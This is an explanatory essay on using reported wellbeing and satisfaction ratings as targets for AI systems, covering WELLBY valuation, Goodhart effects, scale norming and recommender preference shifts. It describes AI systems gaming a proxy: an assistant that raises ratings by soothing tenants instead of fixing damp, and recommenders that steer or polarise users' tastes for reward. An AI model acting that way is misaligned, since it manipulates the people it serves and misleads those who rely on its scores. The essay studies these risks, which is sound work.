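# Measured wellbeing and freedom as targets for AI systems that serve populations

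## Reported wellbeing, freedom and what pacification would mean

Reported wellbeing is what people say about how they feel or how their lives are going, usually as a number on a scale. National statistical offices collect it in household surveys. Firms, hospitals and councils collect a narrower measure, the satisfaction rating, which is a person's score for one service or conversation. Both are possible targets for an AI system that serves many people. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues argue in *Positive AI* (2024) that wellbeing covers much of what people fear AI might damage, and that researchers have long experience of measuring it, so an algorithm might be able to optimise it. They note that Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI.

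Reported wellbeing scores rise when people's lives improve, but they can also rise when people expect less, attempt less or stop complaining. Pacification is a name for the bad cases of this second kind of increase.

Suppose a city gives its residents an AI assistant that books housing repairs, explains benefit decisions, finds school places and takes complaints. After every conversation it asks for a rating from one to five, and the firm that runs it earns more when the average rating rises. A tenant with a damp bedroom wall might give the conversation a five if the assistant gets the wall fixed, but might also give it a five if the assistant instead explains, patiently and warmly, that damp is common in older buildings and that most people wait months.

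### What the surveys ask

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, splits subjective wellbeing into three parts in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025): life evaluation (a considered judgement on one's life), affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (roughly, the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile). By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected figures on life satisfaction.

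The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the standard life satisfaction question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers run from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". Mood questions ask how happy, worried, calm or sad a person felt yesterday, from 0 for not at all to 10 for all of the time. Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against using the mood questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. A service rating is narrower than either, something like "How satisfied were you with the help you received today?" The tenant could give the conversation a five, remember yesterday as pleasant enough and still rate life as a whole at 4.

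National averages move slowly. *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), from Britain's Office for National Statistics, gives mean life satisfaction as 7.5 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 7.7 in the first quarter of 2019. A fall of 0.2 is not trivial, since the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report Summary 2026* (2026) reports that becoming widowed or unemployed goes with an average drop of 0.7.

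### What a point is worth

The British government assigns a monetary value to the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a programme raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, an official enters a benefit of £2,600 (0.2 × £13,000) per participant for each year.

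That remains the official figure. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when appraising significant public spending, defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the supplementary guidance for its value. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She announced no update in her answer, which is recorded in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Officials do adjust the figure for later years, multiplying it by the rise in prices and by the rise in real GDP per head to the power of 1.3. Isaac Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, puts the WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

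The £13,000 is the midpoint of two different calculations. The lower one starts from the Treasury's existing value for a year of life in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems average about 8 for life satisfaction, and the Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is about as bad as death. A healthy year is therefore worth 7 points, and one point is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023. The higher calculation starts from income. If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at a rate *β*, a point is worth income divided by *β*. Average earnings of £30,673 and a *β* of 1.96 give £15,649. Neither calculation rests on very firm assumptions. One small British study put the as-bad-as-death score nearer 2, which would by itself raise the lower figure to about £11,700.

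More important for the damp tenant, the calculation doesn't account for why people's answers changed. In a city of a million adults, an average rise of 0.2 points in life satisfaction produces 200,000 WELLBYs a year, worth £2.6 billion at the central value. The total is the same whether the city fixed the damp or tenants stopped minding it. As a partial safeguard, HM Treasury lets officials compare options on wellbeing alone only where wellbeing captures every outcome a proposal affects, and the UK government tells them that no single summary figure determines value for money.

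### From measure to target

A number behaves differently when somebody gains by raising it than when people only watch it. A target here is a quantity whose rise earns a system or an organisation a reward. Most targets are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what matters. The city wants to help its residents but cannot observe help directly, so it bases payment on ratings.

As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control, and Marilyn Strathern later extended the point to all measures, which stop measuring well once people aim at them.

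Training an assistant on ratings need not fail at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how, in machine learning, high scores usually reflect real quality early in training and later come mostly from superficial correlates of quality. The city's assistant would first learn to answer the question, find the right form and stop being curt, so its ratings and its helpfulness would rise together. Once those gains run out, much of the remaining difference between a four and a five would come from tone, reassurance and how much the tenant was hoping for, and further training would act on those.

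Suppose the rating *M* equals the real help *G* plus a discrepancy *ξ*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the effect on *G* of selecting ever harder for a high *M* depends on how often *ξ* takes extreme values compared with *G*. When large discrepancies are rare, selecting for a higher rating also increases help. As they become more common, the link between rating and help at the top of the scale weakens to nothing, and further optimisation is useless. When they are more common still, the link turns negative, so the rating rises while the help gets worse. This result is especially worrying for satisfaction ratings, because it is much easier to soothe someone about a damp wall than to get the wall repaired.

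David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sort such failures into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the city they might look like this:

- Regressional: the style of reply with the best ratings owes part of its lead to luck, say a run of cheerful residents.
- Extremal: ratings track help well between 2 and 4, and badly above 4.8.
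- Causal: tenants with dry walls are content, but making tenants content does not dry walls.
- Adversarial: somebody who knows how the city computes the score works to move it.

Pacification is mostly a causal failure, though an extreme score makes it more likely. It can happen even if nobody at the city or the firm wants docile tenants. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, the common finding in this literature is that the gap between a proxy and its target widens with optimisation pressure and comes from the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

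Surveys have another weakness because respondents know what their answers are for. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) argue that a national happiness index becomes untrustworthy once a government makes it a policy goal, because citizens gain a reason to answer strategically and the government gains a reason to manipulate the index. Their argument rests on incentives, but the government does have such an incentive. Using British data from 1996 to 2025, the World Wellbeing Movement reports that higher wellbeing increases the governing side's vote share at general elections.

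### Where the score sits

The pressure to raise the score depends on who or what is optimising it. It is strongest when an AI is trained directly on the score. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned high ratings, so it could learn to offer reassurance instead of repairs without anyone deciding that it should. Such a system would probably learn from quick ratings rather than from life satisfaction because, as van der Maden and colleagues point out, wellbeing changes slowly and AI optimisation cycles are fast.

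In many offices, the score will be a target for staff rather than for the AI itself. The city sets its housing managers a satisfaction target, and the managers use AI to draft letters, rank complaints and choose when to send out the survey. The software then makes them better at whatever they were already inclined to do. A manager can also refuse to send a misleading letter or tell a journalist about it, a check that is missing when an assistant is trained directly on the score.

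A government that chooses policies by expected wellbeing is even further from the feedback loop. Officials take an effect from past studies, multiply it by £13,000 and compare options. Most respondents in those studies answered before anyone had a stake in the decision, so there is little room to manipulate the answers in the short run. But the government's reach is much greater, because policy determines what residents are able to do at all. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, rejects the idea of government as a maximiser of aggregate wellbeing, partly because of the incentives to manipulate and misreport. Frey and Stutzer add that such a government reduces citizens to "metric stations". This second objection would apply even if the survey were perfectly accurate, because it concerns people's standing in the decision.

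### Three senses of freedom

In its plainest sense, freedom means having options. A person's option set is everything they could actually do or become from their current position. The economist Amartya Sen uses "capability" to mean a real opportunity to do or be something one has reason to value. A right of appeal that a tenant has never heard of adds very little to their real opportunities. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should aim at something close to this. They base their measure of power on the wide range of goals a person could attain, regardless of what that person currently wants. On this view, a tenant who no longer wants to move still loses something when moving becomes impossible.

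Freedom can also mean the ability to form, re-examine and revise one's own aims. Someone can have plenty of options and still have little say in what they want. If every conversation slightly lowers the tenant's idea of a decent flat, the tenant stops thinking about the transfer list even though it is still open. Surveys come close to measuring this kind of freedom, since the OECD counts feeling competent and autonomous as part of eudaimonia. But skilful influence would leave people still feeling autonomous, so a survey could miss it.

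Non-domination is freedom from another's unchecked power, even when that power is used kindly. Political philosophers in the republican tradition illustrate it with the slave of a gentle master, who can do mostly as he pleases but is still a slave. If the firm behind the assistant could send any tenant to the back of the repair queue without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, but never did, tenants would have many options and aims of their own, but only as long as the firm's goodwill lasted. A check on the firm, such as a published rule or an independent appeal, would remedy this, though satisfaction ratings might not change when it was introduced.

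Freedom and reported wellbeing often rise and fall together in ordinary conditions. HM Treasury lists the ability to influence decisions among the things that matter for wellbeing, and cites research in which people preferred a less favourable outcome if it was reached by a fair process. A satisfaction score may therefore be a tolerable guide to both, as long as nobody uses it as a target.

### Pacification and its neighbours

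Pacification has three signs, all of which must be present: the person reports being more content; they lose options or skills, or try less to change things; and they would reject this exchange if the system had not shaped their judgement.

A year later, the tenant gives the assistant only fives. The wall is still damp, but the tenant has stopped reporting it, no longer remembers how the complaints procedure works and has let a transfer application lapse. The tenant would have been appalled if someone had described this year to them before the first conversation.

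The loss of people's effort to change their circumstances deserves as much attention as the loss of their options. The OECD cites studies in which job dissatisfaction predicts quitting and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce. Discontent often precedes change, so a system that relieves discontent with a job without improving the job may well keep people from leaving it.

The third sign is hard to check because nobody can interview the tenant as they would have been without the assistant's influence. Possible substitutes are what the tenant asked for beforehand, what similar tenants say in a city without the assistant, and what this tenant says after learning how the system earned its ratings. All are imperfect because people also change their minds for good reasons.

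Without that sign, however, the definition would include ordinary comfort. An assistant that books a repair in two minutes and saves a tenant an afternoon on the phone raises contentment and reduces effort. The tenant may even forget how to fill in the form, but few people would want to go back to arranging repairs themselves.

Freely chosen contentment is a separate case. A tenant who knows their legal rights and how the transfer list works may decide that good neighbours make up for a bit of damp, drop their transfer application and spend their evenings singing in a choir. The tenant now wants less and has given up an option, but would defend the choice to anyone, including their earlier self. Adaptive preferences, in which people come to want only what they can get, are harder to classify, partly because they can form without anyone steering the person towards them.

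Falsification can also raise the score without making anyone more content. The firm may drop the lowest ratings from the average or survey only tenants whose repairs are finished, or tenants may tick five because they fear losing their place in the queue. An auditor who asked a fair sample of tenants the same question in confidence would have a good chance of catching all of this. The same audit would find nothing wrong in a pacified city, because tenants there answer sincerely.

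## How a wellbeing score can rise without a better life

Auditors can catch falsified ratings, but other rises in a score are harder to interpret. An average score depends on people's circumstances, on what they expect, on how they use the scale and on who answers the survey. A toy model covers the parts that belong to a single person:

report = 5 + (circumstances − expectations) + reporting shift

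Someone whose circumstances just meet their expectations reports 5 on a scale of 0 to 10. The reporting shift is how many points a person adds or takes off for the same feeling, as a generous or harsh marker would. If the tenant with the damp wall has circumstances of 4, expectations of 6 and no reporting shift, they report 3. Their report would rise to 5 if their circumstances improved to 6, their expectations fell to 4, or their reporting shift rose to 2.

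| | Circumstances | Expectations | Reporting shift | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Builders repair the wall | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| The tenant expects less | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The tenant marks more generously | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The bracketed term in the formula stands for how the tenant feels. It rises from −2 to 0 when builders repair the wall or when the tenant comes to expect less, so the tenant feels better in either case. In the last row, the tenant feels just as bad as before but picks a higher number. Anyone who sees only the 5 can't tell which of these happened.

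A group's average wellbeing score can also rise when the people who answer change. Five tenants who score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8 average 5.6. If the tenant who scored 2 stops answering, the other four average 6.5, although nobody's life, feelings or use of the scale has changed.

### How far people adapt

People often get used to a lasting change in their lives, and their feelings drift back towards where they were before. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. In this model, people's expectations rise or fall with their circumstances.

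The study that made the idea famous compared lottery winners, accident victims and a control group (Brickman and colleagues, 1978). The accident victims were significantly less satisfied than the controls. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the samples were tiny and that the paper makes neither of the claims people still cite it for, that winners end up no happier than anyone else and that paraplegics end up no less happy.

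Oswald and Powdthavee followed people in a British household survey who became too disabled to work. On a scale from 1 to 7, people without a disability averaged 5.28, disabled people who could still manage everyday activities averaged 4.69, and those who could not averaged 4.05. The economists then tested whether scores recovered as people spent longer disabled. They estimated this adaptation at about 50% of the initial drop for the moderately disabled and 30% for the severely disabled, so a severe disability that at first lowers someone's score by one point would still lower it by 0.7 later.

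Researchers disagree about whether people adapt to disability at all. The psychologist Richard Lucas, working independently with the same surveys as Oswald and Powdthavee, found essentially no adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee attribute the difference to method, though they say they can't be certain. They compared each person with the same person in other years, while Lucas used a multi-level model that also draws on differences between people.

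For some other events, adaptation looks complete. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty yearly surveys of West Germans, with more than 130,000 observations, to compare each person's satisfaction before and after an event. They could not reject the hypothesis of complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or a layoff. This does not prove that adaptation was complete, and the evidence is especially limited for widowed men because the sample included only 123 of them.

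Unemployment was the exception. Clark and colleagues observed 1,087 men entering unemployment and found little sign that those who stayed unemployed got used to it. A layoff is over in a day and many people find other work, which may be why the result for layoffs was so different. Unemployment may also lower satisfaction after it ends. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* follows 355 East Germans of the same age, half of whom had experienced unemployment by 1996. It reports that by 2016 only 2% were out of work, yet those who had ever been unemployed were still less satisfied than those who never had been. Some of that gap may have existed beforehand, since relatively unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, as Clark and colleagues note.

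Expectations fall to meet worse circumstances, but how far they fall depends heavily on the misfortune. A city whose tenants have got used to damp may well have unemployed residents who haven't got used to unemployment at all.

### When a 7 stops meaning 7

Adaptation changes how people feel, but scores can also drift because people change what they mean by the numbers, which researchers call scale norming or rescaling. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) gives the example of Tongans who entered a visa lottery for New Zealand. Two to five years later, researchers asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder running from the poorest people to the richest. The winners had higher real incomes but placed themselves no higher than the losers did. When the researchers asked the winners where they had stood back in Tonga, they put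 their former selves 0.75 steps lower. The winners seem to have known that they were better off and to have changed what they meant by each step.

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, is one account of how a ladder moves. In this theory, people judge something by how far it lies between the worst and best cases they have in mind, and by the share of the other cases it beats. Their judgement is a weighted average of the two. Suppose the tenant knows of five flats, of quality 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and lives in the 4. That flat is a quarter of the way up the range and beats one of the four others, so with equal weights the judgement is 0.25, or 2.5 out of 10. Now suppose the tenant hears only about flats of quality 2, 3, 3 and 6. The same flat is halfway up the range and beats three of the four others, so the judgement is (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625,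 or 6.25 out of 10. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the tenant now feels better about the flat or only grades it differently.

Medical researchers have studied rescaling the longest, and call it "response shift". Fabian retells a case in which researchers asked a man in early chemotherapy whether he was limited in his hobbies. His hobby was gardening, and he answered "quite a bit". Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all, had taken up reading, and answered "a little". He may have discovered that he liked reading, or he may just have stopped counting gardening as a hobby. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic* cites a similarly puzzling study in which people with complete traumatic tetraplegia reported life satisfaction close to or above that of people with no impairment. The paper suggests that real adaptation and response shift may both be at work.

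Researchers usually test for response shift by asking patients after treatment to rate their earlier state again, then comparing the new rating with the original. In a meta-analysis of 19 such studies, which Fabian reviews, the shifts went in different directions and were generally small. The method also depends heavily on memory. In one experiment, students took a study-skills course that had no effect on their skills. Those who rated themselves 6 out of 10 at the end remembered starting at 4, apparently because they assumed the course must have helped.

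To hold memory constant, Fabian asked 278 master's students and a representative sample of 1,050 Australians to draw a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years, and to give one number for their satisfaction now and another for ten years ago. Faulty memory should distort the line and the numbers in the same way. 13.6% of respondents gave answers that pointed to scale norming, such as a steep climb in the drawing with no change in the numbers. That figure is probably too high, because more than half of it comes from people whose line and numbers moved in opposite directions, and some of them may have been careless. Only 1.5% of respondents combined a very large change in the drawing with no change in the numbers.

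### What a steady average can hide

Prati and Senik (2026) try to correct for rescaling in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*. They write a reported score as (*h* − *k*) / *d*, where *h* is the person's true satisfaction, *k* is how far the whole scale has shifted upwards, and *d* is the factor by which it has stretched. Someone whose true satisfaction is 8 reports 8 at first, 6 if the scale shifts up by two points, and about 7.3 if it instead stretches by a tenth.

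To estimate how much the scale has slid or stretched, Prati and Senik compare how people rated their lives at the time with how they later rate the same period. When people rate their past and present lives today, they use today's scale for both. Memory errors also affect this comparison, so the researchers asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall where they had stood. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points lower than the original ones, and Prati and Senik subtract that bias.

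In the United States, reported satisfaction shows no clear trend between 1959 and 2008 after adjusting for changes in the source of the polls, although income per head almost tripled. But in every poll, Americans said they were better off than five years earlier, by 0.74 points on average. If they were right, and the whole scale shifted upward over time, satisfaction roughly doubled over the half-century. If the scale instead stretched to cover a wider range of satisfaction, it grew to about two and a half times its starting level.

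Ukraine is the more worrying case for anyone who uses the score to guide decisions. Average satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But Ukrainians in 2023 remembered 2018 as about two points better than people had rated it at the time. Prati and Senik estimate that satisfaction had fallen by about two points, but that people's use of the scale had shifted by the same amount, so a 10 in 2023 meant what an 8 had meant before. In the toy model, that is a fall of 2 in circumstances and a reporting shift of +2. Selection may explain some of the gap between remembered and recorded satisfaction, because millions of people had left the country and those who stayed may have been more satisfied in 2018.

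The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale during the pandemic. Germans reported slightly higher satisfaction in 2020 than before, but looking back in the same survey in 2022, they rated 2020 as clearly worse than the years before it.

All of this assumes that people remember roughly how they felt. Richard Easterlin, the economist who first noticed that satisfaction stays flat as countries grow richer, thinks they instead recall their old income, judge it by today's standards and conclude that they must have been less happy. In his account, rising incomes raise aspirations just as fast, so satisfaction really does stay flat. Prati and Senik accept that both accounts predict the same series of scores and that no study has definitively shown which is right.

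Some evidence from a British panel supports the corrected measure. Life events such as a new job or paying off a debt explained 10% to 14% of its variation, against 3% to 6% for the ordinary score. But respondents recalled the events and their past satisfaction in the same interview, which weakens this evidence. Someone who has just reported a promotion has a reason to remember the previous year as worse.

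### Whether scores can be compared

People may also differ from one another in how they use a rating scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested this with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everybody, so any difference in the ratings comes from how people use the scale. They found substantial differences among about 3,350 online workers, and these differences correlated with demographic characteristics. Some people also use only a few favourite numbers. Barrington Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does so, and argues that this has made schooling look less valuable for life satisfaction than it is.

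Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more radical objection in 2019. Survey answers rank wellbeing, so a 7 is better than a 6, but the step from 6 to 7 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose everyone in one city scores 6, while in another half score 4 and half score 7. The first city has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But if the step from 6 to 7 is worth three ordinary steps, the 7s count as 9s and the second city leads with an average of 6.5. Bond and Lang showed that rescaling the answers in this way can reverse virtually any finding from such scales, except where one group has more people above every cut-off (more above 3, more above 4 and so on).

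Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, studied how much stretching is realistic. In April 2026 they gave 1,127 people in Britain and the United States a slider for each number from 0 to 10 and asked them to space the numbers as they had understood them when answering. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step takes up the whole scale, the average was about 0.17. Most of their other methods gave similar or lower figures. People's steps are therefore somewhat uneven, but far less uneven than in the worst cases in Bond and Lang's argument.

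Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the analyses in 73 published papers on wellbeing. Plausible stretching of the scale could reverse the sign of about 25% of the results, compared with about 60% if any stretching is allowed. The most precisely estimated results were much less likely to reverse. Ratios between effects were fragile, however. The spacing of the scale hardly affects whether unemployment is found to be bad for people, but it greatly affects the estimate of how much income would make up for it. This matters for the WELLBY because the higher of the Treasury's two calculations depends on how many points of satisfaction a given rise in income adds.

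The best defence of wellbeing scores is that they predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used long-running surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia, with a sample of about 700,000. They checked whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved house, separated, changed job or went to hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than a set of facts about income, employment, education and family. Some margins are thin (for moving house in Germany, the score explained 9.1% of the variation and the set of facts 8.9%), but the pattern holds within individuals as well as between them. The link between score and outcome is also close to a straight line, which it probably wouldn't be if people picked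 their scores arbitrarily.

This is good evidence that satisfaction scores are informative in ordinary surveys, but much weaker evidence about scores that somebody is trying to raise. When an assistant is rewarded for this year's average beating last year's, stable differences in how people use the scale matter little, but changes in how the same person uses it from one year to the next matter a lot. Kaiser and Lepinteur's sliders don't address those changes because they capture a single moment.

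### Who is left to answer

Even in careful research, an average score can rise substantially because less satisfied people drop out. About a third of the 1,502 people in Prati and Senik's British panel did not return after a year. Suppose a panel like that averages 7.0 and the third who leave average 6.4. Those who remain then average 7.3, a rise of 0.3, which is larger than the fall in British life satisfaction between 2019 and 2026. Because the 6.4 is invented, this example shows only how much drop-out could raise a score. Prati and Senik avoid the problem by comparing only people who answered both times.

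A service that collects ratings after each conversation usually has no protection against unhappy users dropping out of the ratings. They can hang up, move away or decide that complaining is pointless, and the average rises because their low ratings are missing.

### The cheapest way to a higher score

Raising the tenant's score by improving their circumstances requires a builder. The other ways to raise it take very little effort, though any ranking of them is an inference, since the studies above didn't measure the effort each one takes.

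Selection is probably the easiest way to raise the score, because sending the survey at a different moment takes no extra work and has an immediate effect. But the gain is soon exhausted. In the group of five, losing respondents can raise the average to 8 at most, with two tenants left. Changing how people report is nearly as easy. Fabian cites a finding that people give lower answers about their lives if they are asked about politics first, so moving one question could raise a score. The small effects in the medical studies suggest that this method can't add much in a single year, although the Ukrainian figures suggest that an upheaval can greatly change how people use the scale.

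Lowering expectations takes longer, perhaps many conversations, but each one costs almost nothing to run, and the assistant can send the same few sentences about how common damp is to every tenant in the city. The effect may also last without further effort, because the tenant now sincerely feels better. Research on adaptation suggests some limits. People don't readily get used to unemployment on their own, so an assistant that serves unemployed people might raise their scores less through reassurance, unless it can change how they feel more than time does.

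Selection and reporting shifts are mismeasurement. They can do serious damage, for instance by sending public money to a programme that did nothing, but they aren't pacification, because they don't make anyone more content. Lower expectations do make people more content, and whether that is pacification depends on what people give up. Someone who accepts a permanent injury usually gives up nothing they could have kept, but a tenant who accepts damp that the landlord has a duty to fix may go without a dry bedroom they could have had.

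In some cases, how a person uses the scale and how they feel both change. Fabian describes gratitude exercises, in which a person deliberately judges life by a lower standard and feels better as a result. A person who chooses the exercise during a lockdown is in a different position from a tenant whom the assistant nudges into it whenever repairs come up.

Kaiser and Oswald's results suggest a partial test. If satisfaction with housing rises while tenants keep moving out at the same rate, the rise probably comes from reporting or selection. If fewer move out, the remaining tenants may well feel better, but that could be because the city fixed the damp or because it persuaded them to be satisfied with their flats. Moves also fall when the transfer list closes. Distinguishing these cases requires information about the flats themselves, such as repair records and damp readings.

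## How a learning system comes to change what people want

Any system that earns rewards from people's reactions over many interactions can gain by changing what they want, because its early choices affect their later reactions. An assistant that persuades tenants to be satisfied with damp flats is one example. When a system changes what the people it serves want, the change is called an induced preference shift. Researchers first studied these shifts in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, songs or articles to show someone, and later in chatbots.

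### Ten rounds with one user

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item per round. Each item is either demanding, such as a long documentary, or soothing, such as a clip of someone restoring old furniture. The user's enjoyment is 0.6 for a demanding item and 0.3 for a soothing one. But seeing a single soothing item changes the user's taste, so every later soothing item scores 1.0.

The firm uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries out different choices and gradually favours those that led to a higher total reward. Here the reward is the sum of the user's scores over ten rounds. Ten demanding items earn 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. Ten soothing items earn 0.3 + 9 × 1.0 = 9.3. Training could find the second strategy like this:

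1. At first the recommender chooses more or less at random, so some users happen to see a soothing item early on.
2. Those users score later soothing items at 1.0, which raises their ten-round totals.
3. Training makes every choice that preceded a high total more likely, including the opening soothing item, which itself scored only 0.3.
4. After enough users, the recommender opens with a soothing item every time and shows nothing else.

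The scores rose, which was all the engineers had asked for. Judged by the user's original tastes, ten soothing items are worth 10 × 0.3 = 3.0, half as much as ten demanding ones. But if asked after round ten, the user would sincerely say that they loved the recommendations.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm found a strategy of this kind. The algorithm recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for clicks. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised users' chance of later clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this effect on studies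 in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's political position. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. By the second half, the user had moved further left, and the recommender showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists the kinds of articles they already liked, since it had no way to shift their views.

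Polarising users earned the system little extra reward. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much. Training still produced the polarising strategy every time the researchers repeated it. But they had built the polarisation effect into their simulated users, so the result shows only that a learner will exploit such an effect where one exists.

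Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their test, a recommender exploits user tampering if it ever makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The test doesn't involve intentions. The ten-round recommender meets it, because it would never show a soothing item if such items always scored 0.3.

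### Looking only one round ahead

One remedy is to reward the recommender only for the current item. It then shows a demanding item, which earns 0.6, instead of steering the user's taste, which earns 0.3 in the current round. The user's taste does not change, so the recommender makes the same choice in all ten rounds. This removes the incentive to steer, but the incentive returns if the recommender maximizes reward over even two rounds, because steering then earns 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, while showing demanding items earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

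Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version of this for a person with two possible states and no way back from the second. If the average score per round after the person moves to the second state can be higher than the best average possible without the move, a system that maximises scores over a long enough horizon will cause that move. In the ten-round example, the average is 1.0 after the move and 0.6 without it.

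Short-sighted systems can still shift tastes by accident. Many recommenders sometimes choose items at random to learn how users respond. Suppose this one always has accurate information about the user's current tastes, but in one round out of ten it chooses between the two kinds of item at random, with equal odds. The chance of a soothing item is then 5% per round, so about 40% of users see at least one within ten rounds. For those users, soothing items score 1.0 from then on, so even a recommender that looks only one round ahead will keep showing them.

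Tastes can also drift when the recommender isn't learning anything. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's tastes as an arrow *p* and an item as an arrow *q*, both of length 1. How much the person likes the item is *p*·*q*, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. After each item, the new tastes point in the direction of

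*p* + *η*(*p*·*q*)*q*

where *η* is how impressionable the person is. People therefore move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If *η* is 0.1 and the recommender shows the same item again and again, liking rises from 0.3 to 0.63 after ten showings and 0.90 after twenty.

In this model, a recommender can get high ratings almost trivially by finding something the user mildly likes and repeating it. The model does not account for people getting bored. Dean and Morgenstern think keeping people's tastes roughly where they were is a more interesting goal, and they show how to choose a mix of items that does so if the catalogue is varied enough. Users may also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting, though this would only help people who had noticed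 the drift.

Even a short-sighted system has an incentive to influence people when doing so brings an immediate reward. For example, a misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next round will choose that headline, while one with a longer horizon might not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Lengthening the horizon removes some bad incentives but adds others.

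It's also hard to make a system short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a small game in which cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A learner that adjusts only to its current reward should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, the learners often cooperated. Each still adjusted only to its current reward, but those that happened to have cooperated earlier had higher scores at selection, so they were copied.

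Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they argue that changing the training method can reveal it. A firm could easily make such a change by accident. If it trained twenty short-sighted assistants and kept the one with the best ratings after three months, it would favour any assistant that had happened to lower tenants' expectations in the first month.

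This behavior can arise without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a common algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time even though it was set to ignore all future rewards. It rarely changed its move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and it credited the current move with the reward produced by the earlier one.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Users whose interests the recommender served badly gradually left. This is the drop-out problem again, but here the system gains from it. To prevent this, the researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked well in the small games but not in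 the news simulation.

The more recent *MONA* (2025) keeps the short-sighted training but adds an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. In the ten-round example, an overseer who disapproved of steering could mark down the first soothing item, and the recommender would get no credit for the scores of 1.0 that followed. It could still learn to recommend the dull first lesson of a good course if the overseer understood why that was useful. *MONA* does not address tricks that raise the score in a single step, such as clickbait, on the grounds that they are easier to deal with. It also relies on the overseer to recognise a bad change in someone's tastes.

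### Forecasting the shift before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers forecast how a recommender would change its users' preferences before launching it, and then penalise it for changes they have no reason to trust.

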